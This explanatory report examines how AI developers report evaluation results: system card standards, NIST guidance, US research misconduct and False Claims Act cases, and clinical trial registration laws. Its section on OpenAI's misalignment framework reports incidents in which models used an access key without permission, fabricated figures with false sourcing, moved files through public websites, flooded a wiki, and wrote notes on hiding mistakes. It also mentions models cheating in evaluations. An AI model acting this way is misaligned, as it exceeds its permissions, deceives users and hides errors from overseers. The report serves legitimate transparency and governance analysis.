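Each score has a margin of error of 9 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a margin of √(9² + 9²), or about 13 points. The true difference could be anything from 6 points in the experts' favour to 20 in the model's. The developer should drop the word "above" from the original sentence because the test results don't support it.

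"Expert" is still vague, so the developer must at least report the number of experts, their fields, and their education or experience. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited them and disclose any likely bias, for instance if they all worked in one department.

The experts' score also depends on how the developer tested them. A model can easily beat people who are rushed or have no reason to try. STREAM therefore requires the developer to report how much time and what resources people had. For full credit, the developer must also report their incentives and how much time they actually spent. STREAM also requires disclosure of any important difference between the human and model versions of the test.

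Finally, the card has to identify the version of the model and its safeguards. With all of this included, the sentence becomes:

> We gave a multiple-choice test of 120 questions about failed laboratory experiments to the released version of the model, with its safety filter switched off. Its mean score over ten full runs was 61% (95% confidence interval 52–70%). With the filter on, its mean score over ten runs was 45% (36–54%), and the filter blocked 31 answers. Twelve experts with doctorates in microbiology had a mean score of 54% (45–63%), so we cannot tell whether the model is better than they are. We recruited them by email from one university department, so they may not represent the field. Each answered 40 of the questions, chosen at random. They had two hours and internet access but no AI tools, and typically spent two and a half minutes on a question. We paid them $150 an hour, plus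 $100 for a score above 60%. We report means because we wanted to compare typical performance.

This passage should earn full credit on human comparisons, performance and model version. It also shows how much one omission could matter, because a developer that published only the 45% score could have described the model as below expert level.

The card would still need other details, including the model's prompts and tools and where the answer key came from. It would also need to state which scores would suggest or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose those ranges before the test. Otherwise, a developer could see a score of 61% and then decide that the worrying level starts at 65%.

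STREAM grades only the reporting, so a model card can get full marks for describing a bad test. A developer that reports selectively can also get full marks, because graders cannot score a test that was never mentioned. Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored one.

One criterion may help with this problem by requiring the developer either to report results under major alternative conditions, such as with and without safeguards, or to state that it did no such testing. A developer that wanted to hide an unfavourable run would then have to make a false statement instead of just leaving the run out.

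### Two kinds of card

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all of a model's evaluations. Its review of 68 papers found that reports are often hard to reproduce, to find or understand, and to challenge. The card's tables give the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each ability. They also have space for safety tests and outside risk assessments, and missing entries are marked "N.A".

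Their sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, shows the gaps. It lists 11 capability scores but no metric for six of them, and it has no safety results or outside assessments. A reader can't tell whether nobody ran a safety test or someone ran one and didn't publish it. The sample cards also have no column for uncertainty, so the invented model above would appear with only its 61% score.

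STREAM and EvalCards both require someone to fill in a form. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that such forms have rarely caught on, partly because they duplicate work. Unlike the similarly named EvalCards, their project is a public website that software fills in from existing sources. Its test results come from Every Eval Ever (EEE), a community repository that stores evaluation results in a common format. The software adds benchmark descriptions, which a language model compiles from papers and other documentation, and matches different names for the same model or test.

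For each result, the website shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. When Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, they found large gaps:

- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.
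- For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all pairs.
- In 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 showed scores that differed by more than the website's 5% threshold.

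The last figure probably overstates the real disagreement, since the threshold doesn't account for chance. Two runs of a short benchmark can easily differ by more than 5 points even when both are reported honestly.

The typical benchmark also scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database. For the others, a field may be empty because the software has not linked existing documentation. Settings may likewise be missing from developers' records because the developers published them in a document that the database doesn't cover. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record, but they can show only that the information is missing from the sources they collected.

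They say completeness measures whether the documentation is adequate, not whether the test is rigorous. A benchmark could score 100% even if its answer key is wrong. The website gives no grades or pass marks because the aim is to show gaps and let readers judge.

### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidance on how to run the tests themselves. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on the initial public draft, NIST AI 800-2. The draft divides automated benchmark testing of language models into three stages. In the first, evaluators define what they want to measure and choose a benchmark that measures it. This could prevent some problems that a reporting checklist would only document.

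Princeton SAGE, a university group that commented on the draft, considers its focus on capabilities too narrow. The group wants evaluators to treat reliability as a main objective too, because a model can be accurate on average and still be unreliable.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. Using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, NIST found that a more elaborate statistical model often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. This would help with a comparison like the one between 61% and 54%, where what the developer can claim depends on the margins of error.

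None of this guidance lets outsiders verify whether a developer followed it or reported results truthfully. NIST also runs a programme that tests models on blind data, which would give outsiders a score that doesn't depend on the developer's own run. But PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary, that the first phase accepts only a few outside models, and that NIST warns against reading too much into early results.

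### What happens when developers grade themselves

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. They found that 498 models had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. The amount of safety information was more closely related to who made the model than to its popularity, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation.

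These numbers are much better than Reuel and colleagues' 10.7%, but the two studies measured different things. Chae and colleagues' software searched the cards for safety-related keywords, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could count, though they criticise such warnings for omitting what was tested. Neither study shows how real system cards would score on STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues tried their scoring on several real cards while drafting the standard, but the graded card in their paper is a stylised example.

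Chae and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to make their models look good and may disclose selectively. They propose combining model cards with acceptable use policies, which set out what people may do with a model, and with licences that make those policies binding. They expect selective disclosure to be harder if all three documents have to be consistent with each other.

This part of the remedy seems weak for scores. A licence restricts the people who use a model, and a model can have one even if its card leaves out the worst results. Chae and colleagues also suggest audits by outsiders, community benchmarks, and checks by the sites that host models. These are more promising because someone other than the developer would produce or examine the evidence. But the paper treats them as voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could still decline an audit.

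### Corrections after publication

A system card that is accurate at release can later turn out to be wrong. Dhar and colleagues want every report to link to a form for challenging its claims and to name the team that will respond. Developers would publish their criteria and deadlines for reviewing challenges, and would correct the report or run further tests if a challenge proved right.

Many cards are web pages, so the developer can also change them without being challenged. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that keeps version histories of such pages, recorded changes to OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 on 5 September 2026. Both edits seem minor and mainly affected links. But anyone who relies on a card should keep a dated copy, because the page may change.

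On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means model behaviour that departs from what people intended. The framework sets out which examples the company will report, how disclosure will work and what each report will include. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI now intends to publish sooner, even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour.

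The six reports that came with the framework illustrate what qualifies. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a case in which a model used an exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county. When it didn't find the figures, it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. In other cases, agents exchanged files through public websites, and GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, wrote itself notes on how to hide its mistakes.

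Behaviour like this can undermine a published safety assessment. For instance, if a system card had described Sol as open about its errors, the notes would be evidence against that. The developer would help the card's readers most by linking the new evidence to the claim it contradicts.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to report under it. An episode from earlier that month shows the weakness of this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. The day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised the framework. A fixed policy should make it harder to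 justify withholding such episodes, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI follows it in cases they don't know about.

### Who can require a checklist

None of these checklists gives anyone the power to demand compliance. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and McCaslin and colleagues can publish a low grade but can't compel a developer to improve its card. Guidance documents do refer to one another. For example, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, points readers to NIST AI 800-2 for tests of AI agents. Such references may help establish common practice, but they don't create a duty to follow it.

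Academic conferences can enforce reporting standards by rejecting papers that don't meet them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and McCaslin and colleagues report that similar standards are now widespread at such conferences. Authors have to describe their models, data, code and experiments. Conferences can't enforce these standards on system cards that companies post on their own websites.

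Sites that host open-weight models could play a similar role by refusing to list a model without a complete card. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosts verify cards and, separately, that they delist models repeatedly linked to misuse. Such checks by hosts would not affect a company such as OpenAI when it sells access to a model through its own service. A large customer of that company could require a STREAM-compliant card in its purchase contract, which might give the customer a claim for breach if the card fell short.

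Legislators can go further. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already includes a documentation form intended to work as a model card. In the United States, according to ConductAtlas, H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of disclosure about AI models. A developer could use a system card to comply. How much that would improve reporting depends on what the card would have to contain, since a system card can also include a bare claim such as "the model scores above expert level".

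A developer might also make a voluntary checklist legally relevant by claiming to follow it. If a company falsely advertised that its system cards fully satisfied STREAM, a law against deceptive advertising might apply, and anyone could check the claim by comparing the cards with the 28 criteria.

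## Research misconduct rules and the Duke University case

In American health research, scientists who falsify results can lose their grants, and their employers may owe the government up to three times its loss, whereas no one can fine an AI developer for ignoring a voluntary checklist. The federal regulation 42 CFR Part 93 defines research misconduct and sets out how to investigate it. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money it paid because of a false statement. In 2019, Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a False Claims Act case about allegedly falsified mouse data.

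### What counts as misconduct

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) contains the current text of Part 93, a revision of the 2005 version. The revised text applies to allegations that an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026. Part 93 covers biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service (PHS), a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration.

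Part 93 defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed when proposing a study, carrying it out, reviewing someone else's or reporting the results. Fabrication and falsification mean much the same here as they do for an AI evaluation. Falsification includes omitting data, so a scientist who reports only true numbers can still commit it by leaving out the runs that went badly. The omission has to make the research record inaccurate, and that record includes laboratory notebooks, grant proposals, journal articles and online content.

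A finding of misconduct has three further requirements:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

Research misconduct does not require an intent to deceive. Acting knowingly means being aware of the act, and acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A laboratory head who ignored a warning that a technician was inventing data could be guilty, but one who supervised carelessly and never suspected anything would not be. The rule also has no separate test of materiality, so a false result can be misconduct even if it never influenced anyone's decision.

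Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. The department proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after most people who commented on it called it unnecessary. The curve-fitting fault that METR said had inflated its recent time horizons would be a clear example of honest error. Other cases are harder because a person who falsified a score can also call it a mistake, so investigators need the original records. Under Part 93, it is evidence of misconduct if the accused knowingly destroys records after learning of the allegation or refuses to hand over records they claim to have. This rule does not cover routine deletion before anyone complains, though investigators may still draw conclusions from it.

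The rule normally covers only misconduct from the past six years. It also covers older misconduct if the researcher cited or reused the false data within those six years for their own potential benefit.

### From allegation to sanction

The accused researcher's institution does most of the investigating. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a federal office established in 1993, then reviews the case.

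| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An official at the institution | Whether the allegation is credible, specific and within the rule | "Promptly" |
| Inquiry | An official or committee at the institution | Whether the allegation may have substance | 90 days, unless circumstances justify longer |
| Investigation | The institution | Whether misconduct occurred, who committed it and in what state of mind | Starts within 30 days, ends within 180 unless ORI grants an extension |
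| Federal review | ORI | Whether the institution's work was sound, and whether to make a federal finding | None in the rule |
| Appeal | An administrative law judge | Whether ORI's findings and the proposed sanctions are reasonable and free of material error | The accused has 30 days to file |

The institution must secure the relevant records, if possible before or when it notifies the accused. During the investigation it records and transcribes every interview, and the accused gets 30 days to comment on the draft report. ORI can ask for more evidence, run its own analyses, settle the case, or close it without a finding. The institution has primary responsibility for investigating, but the department may also investigate at any time.

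After a finding of misconduct, the department can require a correction or retraction, reprimand the researcher, impose supervision, or suspend or terminate a grant. It can also try to recover the money spent on the research. Debarment, a separate procedure, disqualifies people from doing business with the federal government. Part 93 itself contains no fines or prison sentences, but ORI can revoke the assurance that an institution needs to receive PHS research money.

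Outsiders may never hear about a case. ORI can publish its own findings but does not have to. The department proposed letting ORI also publish notices of cases in which it made no finding, but dropped the proposal after commenters objected.

### How mouse data became a false claim

The Duke case concerned mouse experiments by a research technician in the university's Airway Physiology Laboratory. The Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million to Settle False Claims* reports the government's allegation that falsified or fabricated data, and statements based on them, affected 30 grants from NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency between 2006 and 2018. Duke had fired the technician in 2013 for embezzlement. According to Bricker Graydon's *Duke University to pay $112 million in research fraud settlement*, the university admitted that the technician had falsified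 some of the work.

Duke's legal problem under the False Claims Act began when fabricated data went into grant applications and progress reports. NIH and the EPA used those documents to decide whom to fund, and the government argued that the agencies paid out money they would otherwise have kept. By that argument, Duke's requests for payment under the grants were false claims, even if the university had spent every dollar on research. The government would have had no claim under the Act if the same data had appeared only in a journal article about privately funded research.

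The U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020) applies to people who act "knowingly", which it defines to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. It requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. The settlement resolved the allegations against Duke without determining liability, so it remains undecided whether Duke acted knowingly.

The whistleblower, former Duke research analyst Joseph Thomas, claimed that the data affected as much as $200 million in grants, according to a New York Times report quoted in KFF Health News' *Duke University To Pay $112.5M Over Allegations That Researchers Submitted False Data*. Damages under the Act can be triple the government's loss, which is consistent with the exposure of up to $600 million reported in Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case*. Duke settled for less than a fifth of that amount.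 JURIST's *Duke agrees to $112.5 million settlement with US in False Claims Act* (2019) describes the settlement as repayment of grant money plus penalties.

### Suing on the government's behalf

Thomas brought the case under a procedure called *qui tam*, which lets a private person sue in the government's name over a false claim and keep part of what the government recovers. The person files the complaint under seal and gives the government a copy with the supporting evidence. The government has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, and courts can extend the deadline.

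If the government joins the lawsuit, the whistleblower receives 15–25% of the recovery, according to the Department of Justice's *FCA Primer* (2011). If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the case alone and receive 25–30%. The government declined to join the Duke case, so Thomas pursued it himself and received 30%, or $33.75 million. He had filed in 2014, five years before the settlement.

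Some judges doubt that the Constitution allows private people to enforce federal law like this. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that a Florida district court held *qui tam* suits unconstitutional on the ground that whistleblowers are not properly appointed officers. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026 but sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court. A challenge was also pending in the Third Circuit in October, and the firm expects the question to reach the Supreme Court. If the challengers win, cases that the government declines to join, such as Duke's, would probably disappear.

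### Dana-Farber's settlement

In the most recent comparable case, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million. The whistleblower, Sholto David, was not an employee. According to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025), he posted his allegations about three months before he sued in April 2024, and they played a key role in the institute's decision to retract or correct dozens of studies.

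According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, Dana-Farber admitted that 14 publications from work under six NIH grants contained misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some reused one image to represent different experimental conditions. The institute also admitted that a supervising researcher had failed to provide enough oversight, so it spent grant money on costs the grants did not allow. A second researcher won four grants with applications that described a 2015 article in *Nature Medicine* without disclosing that some of its images and data were misrepresented.

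For the first six grants, the government contended that Dana-Farber had falsely certified that it was following the grant terms, which make lead researchers responsible for the proper conduct of the work. For the other four, it argued that the institute had certified that its applications were true, complete and accurate, and that NIH had relied on them. The first argument is more worrying for an employer, because under it poor supervision could lead to a false claim.

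According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), about $8.57 million of the payment was restitution, so Dana-Farber paid 1.75 times that amount in total. It received credit for cooperating. David's share was 17.5%, or $2.625 million. The agreement does not release individuals from liability or Dana-Farber from possible criminal liability. No court has decided whether the institute broke the law.

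Bloomberg Law noted after the Duke settlement that False Claims Act cases against universities rarely involve tampering with scientific data. For instance, Ohio State University's $2.1 million settlement in August 2026 concerned undisclosed ties between its faculty and the Chinese government, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Ohio State University settles DOJ allegations for $2.1M*.

### A falsified evaluation in a system card

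Suppose that an AI company runs a test of biological-weapons knowledge on a new model ten times and gets a mean score of 61%. It has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more. An employee deletes the four highest runs, which averaged 70%, and the system card reports a mean of 55% "across all runs". (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Leaving out the four runs fits the definition of falsification well, because the card no longer represents what the company did. The employee also acted intentionally. An executive who approved the card with no reason for suspicion would not have been even reckless.

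Hiding runs while claiming to report all of them departs from accepted practice in any science. It would be harder to show that a developer departed from accepted practice by testing 27 variants on a leaderboard and publishing only the best, because many developers might do the same. Part 93 also refers to the norms of researchers and institutions that seek PHS awards, and those norms may barely address leaderboards. A checklist like STREAM could eventually provide better evidence of what AI researchers expect of one another.

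Proof would depend on the logs. If backups of the ten runs survived, investigators could simply recalculate the mean.

But the case fails on jurisdiction. Part 93 counts industrial laboratories as institutions, so companies are not automatically exempt, but it covers only work that has PHS support or was part of an application for it. The rule also defines research in terms of biological causes and effects, diseases, treatments and related matters. A test of biological-weapons knowledge might just qualify, but a coding benchmark almost certainly would not. If a company had an NIH grant for a diagnostic tool, the rule still would not cover its unrelated chatbot.

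Even if Part 93 applied, the company would be the first to investigate itself. The rule bars people from handling a case if they have unresolved conflicts of interest involving the accused, the accuser or the witnesses, but it does not bar people whose employer would lose money from a finding of misconduct. Findings under Part 93 also concern individuals, so the company could blame one employee for a practice that managers had encouraged.

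### Where federal money reaches AI results

Part 93 would apply in full, however, if a hospital used an NIH grant to test an AI system that reads scans and its researchers removed the missed tumours from the results. Other federal agencies may have jurisdiction over research that they fund, and Part 93 provides for one agency to take the lead when several have jurisdiction. The False Claims Act is not limited to health research, as the EPA grants at Duke illustrate.

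If a paper has a university co-author, the university may also investigate. Part 93 leaves universities free to investigate misconduct unrelated to PHS funding, and many AI papers have authors from both universities and companies. The university could question its own professor and examine the professor's files, but without the company's cooperation it might never see the logs of the deleted runs.

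Government contracts are probably the most important exception. The nearest precedent is the settlement described in the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*, from September 2025. The corporation holds contracts for research at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The government alleged that in December 2020 the corporation and the institute gave the Defense Department a cybersecurity score of 98 for the whole campus, although there was no campus-wide computer system. The government also alleged that the score came from a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment and did not apply to any real system that would handle protected information, and that submitting a score was a condition of winning the contracts.

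An AI developer could do something very similar by giving an agency a safety score from a different model than the one it delivered. If the contract required the score, or if the agency relied on it in choosing the developer, each request for payment could be a false claim. A system card that the agency never consulted would be a much weaker basis for a suit.

Georgia Tech denied the allegations. According to Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit For $875K*, the university argued that the security requirements did not cover its contracts and that the Defense Department had never stopped paying. The second argument could also help an AI company, because an agency that keeps paying after it learns of a false score may not have considered the score material. The $875,000 settlement, which also covered other alleged security failures, was less than 3% of the two contracts'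 combined value of about $31.2 million. No court ruled on whether the score was false.

If no federal money is involved, prosecutors may still be able to bring charges such as wire or securities fraud. An employee who reported the deleted runs would have to rely on other laws, such as California's SB 53, for protection.

### Journals, conferences and company documents

Academic publishers can act even when the research had no federal funding. A journal can retract a paper, and a conference can withdraw one from its proceedings or refuse its authors' later submissions. These actions can damage a researcher's career and can come sooner than a legal penalty. But editors cannot order a company to hand over its logs, so they often depend on the author's employer to establish what happened. Part 93 lets institutions warn editors about unreliable data while a case is still open. After a finding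 or settlement, ORI may tell a journal or data repository which records need correction.

These sanctions are weaker for preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, because there is no journal acceptance to withdraw. A repository may remove a preprint or attach a notice, but by then others may have copied its numbers into their own papers and leaderboards. Preprints by PHS-funded researchers still fall under Part 93, because an investigation report must list even manuscripts that no journal accepted.

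System cards have no outside editor. If the company in the invented example also published its evaluation as a conference paper, the conference could retract the paper, but the 55% figure would stay in the system card until the company chose to remove it.

### Extending the rule to AI companies

A legislature could apply the research misconduct rules to every frontier developer, whether or not it receives public money. The definitions would need little change because they already cover both omitted and invented data, and they include reckless conduct but not honest mistakes. A duty to secure records as soon as someone makes a credible allegation would be especially useful for AI, where most of the evidence is files that a company can delete.

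Cost is a weak objection because a frontier developer could easily afford the procedures in Part 93. The department estimates that they will take 230 institutions about 221,000 hours a year and cost $24.5 million, or roughly $106,000 per institution.

The funding that makes Part 93 work is harder to replace. A university complies because it could lose its grants, but a company without grants has nothing similar to lose, so the legislature would have to add fines or restrictions on selling the model. It would also need to have someone other than the company conduct the first investigation. Universities have an interest in clearing their own staff too, but a frontier developer's interest may be stronger, because it may be investigating the document that justified releasing its main product.

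The procedure is also slow. The rules allow about 300 days for an inquiry and investigation before ORI begins its review. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and the launch of GPT-6 Astra were about three months apart, so a finding about one model's system card could arrive after most customers had moved on to another model.

Finally, researchers still disagree about how to report many AI results. METR's estimate for Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. A developer could defend more than one way of treating those runs as a difference of opinion. The rule would work better against a developer that concealed its choice, for example by discarding the cheating runs and claiming to have counted them all.

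## Clinical trials: the duty to register and report results

Research misconduct rules apply to scientists who report something false, but do little about a company that keeps an unfavourable study private. A 2007 US law addresses this problem in medicine by requiring companies and researchers to list most trials of drugs and medical devices in a public registry and post the results, even when they are unfavourable. The law followed several scandals over hidden results, including one about an antidepressant for teenagers.

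### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the US as Paxil, in a trial called Study 329. According to MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective*, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

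The protocol, the plan the company wrote in advance, named two main measures of success: the average fall in patients' scores on a standard depression scale, and the share of patients who improved enough to count as responders. Paroxetine was not significantly better than placebo on either measure, but the 2001 article on the trial still concluded that the drug was effective. Fraguas (2016), in *Reanálisis del estudio 329*, notes that this conclusion rested on four measures that the protocol did not specify.

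A researcher who tries enough measures will probably find one on which a useless drug looks good. If the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one among *k* measures is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>. That is about 10% for two measures and 64% for 20. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance is lower, but readers who see only the successes can't allow for the failures.

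*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the original data according to the protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo, and chance could easily explain differences that small. Neither drug beat placebo on any planned measure. Both caused more harm than placebo, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour with paroxetine. This correction came 14 years after the original article.

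### New York's suit against GSK

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK on 2 June 2004. The suit alleged that GSK had conducted at least five studies of Paxil in children and adolescents but released only one, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil Related Suit*. The New York Attorney General's settlement document cites Executive Law § 63(12), a state law against repeated or persistent fraud. GSK called the charges "unfounded" and said it settled to avoid the cost of litigation.

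GSK had a reasonable defence. Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), a law firm's newsletter, points out that the company had given the results of all its paediatric trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had presented the available negative and inconclusive ones at medical conventions. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe Paxil to a 14-year-old would have relied mainly on journals, where the evidence for the drug looked much better than it was.

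GSK settled for $2.5 million less than three months after the suit. Two weeks later it launched the industry's first comprehensive register of trials, according to Dyer's *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (2004). The consent order required GSK to post summaries of all studies completed between 27 December 2000 and the settlement by the end of 2005, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* (2004). GSK also had to post older studies if they were likely to be material to a doctor's judgement. The register probably did more good than the payment, which was tiny for a company of GSK's size.

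Because GSK settled, no court decided whether publishing only the good trials was fraud. British prosecutors considered whether GSK had been too slow to tell the UK regulator about safety problems in under-18s. They dropped the case because the laws at the time were too weak, according to a summary in Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*. Prosecutors can have more success when a company makes a misleading statement about a trial, as in the later conviction of InterMune's chief executive.

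### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) showed that selective publication went well beyond one drug. The study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. Companies had registered the trials with the FDA when seeking approval. The FDA had received the protocols in advance, so its reviewers could judge each trial by the measures the company had planned to use. The researchers looked for a journal article about each trial and compared the article's conclusion with the FDA's.

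| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) seemed positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs' average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs did work on average, but selective publication made them look about a third more effective to doctors reading the journals.

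The 11 trials in the fourth column matter as much as the 22 unpublished ones. A duty to publish something about every trial would have made the 22 public, but the companies could still have presented all of them as successes. Readers can detect that only if they have a record of what each company planned to measure.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison using 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials had been published in journals. Of the other 15, seven had been published as negative, two had been published as positive, and six had not been published. The drugs' benefit was exaggerated by 0.05 standard deviations, about half the earlier figure of 0.10. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the 2007 law from that of the stricter rules medical journals adopted in the same period.

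### What US law requires

The duty comes from section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The detailed rules are in 42 CFR Part 11, which took its current form in 2016, according to eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). The rules apply to trials that assign patients to a treatment, involve a product the FDA regulates, and have some connection to the United States, such as an American hospital or factory. Phase 1 trials, the small early ones that mainly test safety, are exempt, as are small feasibility studies of devices.

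The sponsor, usually the company or university in charge, must first register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov. The entry describes the treatment, the design, who may take part, and the main and secondary outcomes. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to University at Buffalo's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting Requirements Summary Table* (2024), but leading medical journals require it by the time the first patient enrols.

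Results are due a year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. The sponsor must report how many participants started and finished, their characteristics, the planned outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and adverse events, according to Mondaq's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors*. It must also supply the full protocol and statistical analysis plan. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the duty applies even if the product never reaches the market. However, a sponsor seeking a product's first approval can delay the results for up to two more years.

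If results are missing, the FDA can send a preliminary warning called a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance. If the sponsor still does nothing, the agency can send a formal notice giving the sponsor 30 days to comply. The maximum fine is $15,107 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $15,107 for each day of noncompliance after the 30 days, according to the penalty table in eCFR. A company that failed to comply for another year could owe about $5.5 million. That would hurt a university laboratory, but a company might willingly pay it to protect a successful drug.

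The same penalties apply to registry information that is "false or misleading in any particular". Under that wording, an error need not be material or made knowingly, so on paper even a careless one could lead to a fine. But FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement describes the violation as *knowingly* submitting false or misleading information, so sponsors who make honest mistakes are probably fairly safe.

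### How often sponsors comply

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials most likely to be covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, to remind them of their duty.

In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, cites an independent tracker with a different estimate of the missing share, 21.5%. The group attributes the difference partly to the law, because someone has to search each trial's files to find out whether it is covered. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* adds that the FDA did not disclose which period it had examined. Another analysis found that up to 59% of covered trials missed the deadline, but that figure is not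 comparable with the missing share because many late results do eventually appear.

The FDA has rarely used its powers. By April, it had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The first formal notice went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Food and Drug Administration Takes First-Ever Enforcement Action*. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026) reports two more in October, to Duchesnay and Addex, for a total of ten formal notices.

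By early November 2026, the FDA had never fined anyone for failing to report trial results. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, reprinted from Undark, cites an estimate that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion. That figure is mostly theoretical because the daily fines start only after a formal notice. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the FDA refused campaigners' petition for fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its Pre-Notices.

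Still, most covered trials do have results in the registry, so the duty seems to have some effect without fines. Reminders may help too. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*, an opinion piece, reports that reporting rates rose substantially after Europe's drug regulator began emailing researchers, though it had no power to enforce reporting. Many sponsors apparently don't know about the duty or don't keep track of it. But a reminder won't persuade a company that is deliberately hiding a bad result, and those cases matter most.

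Registration also lets outsiders check compliance. The independent tracker can count missing results only because the registry lists trials before their results are due.

### What an AI developer would register

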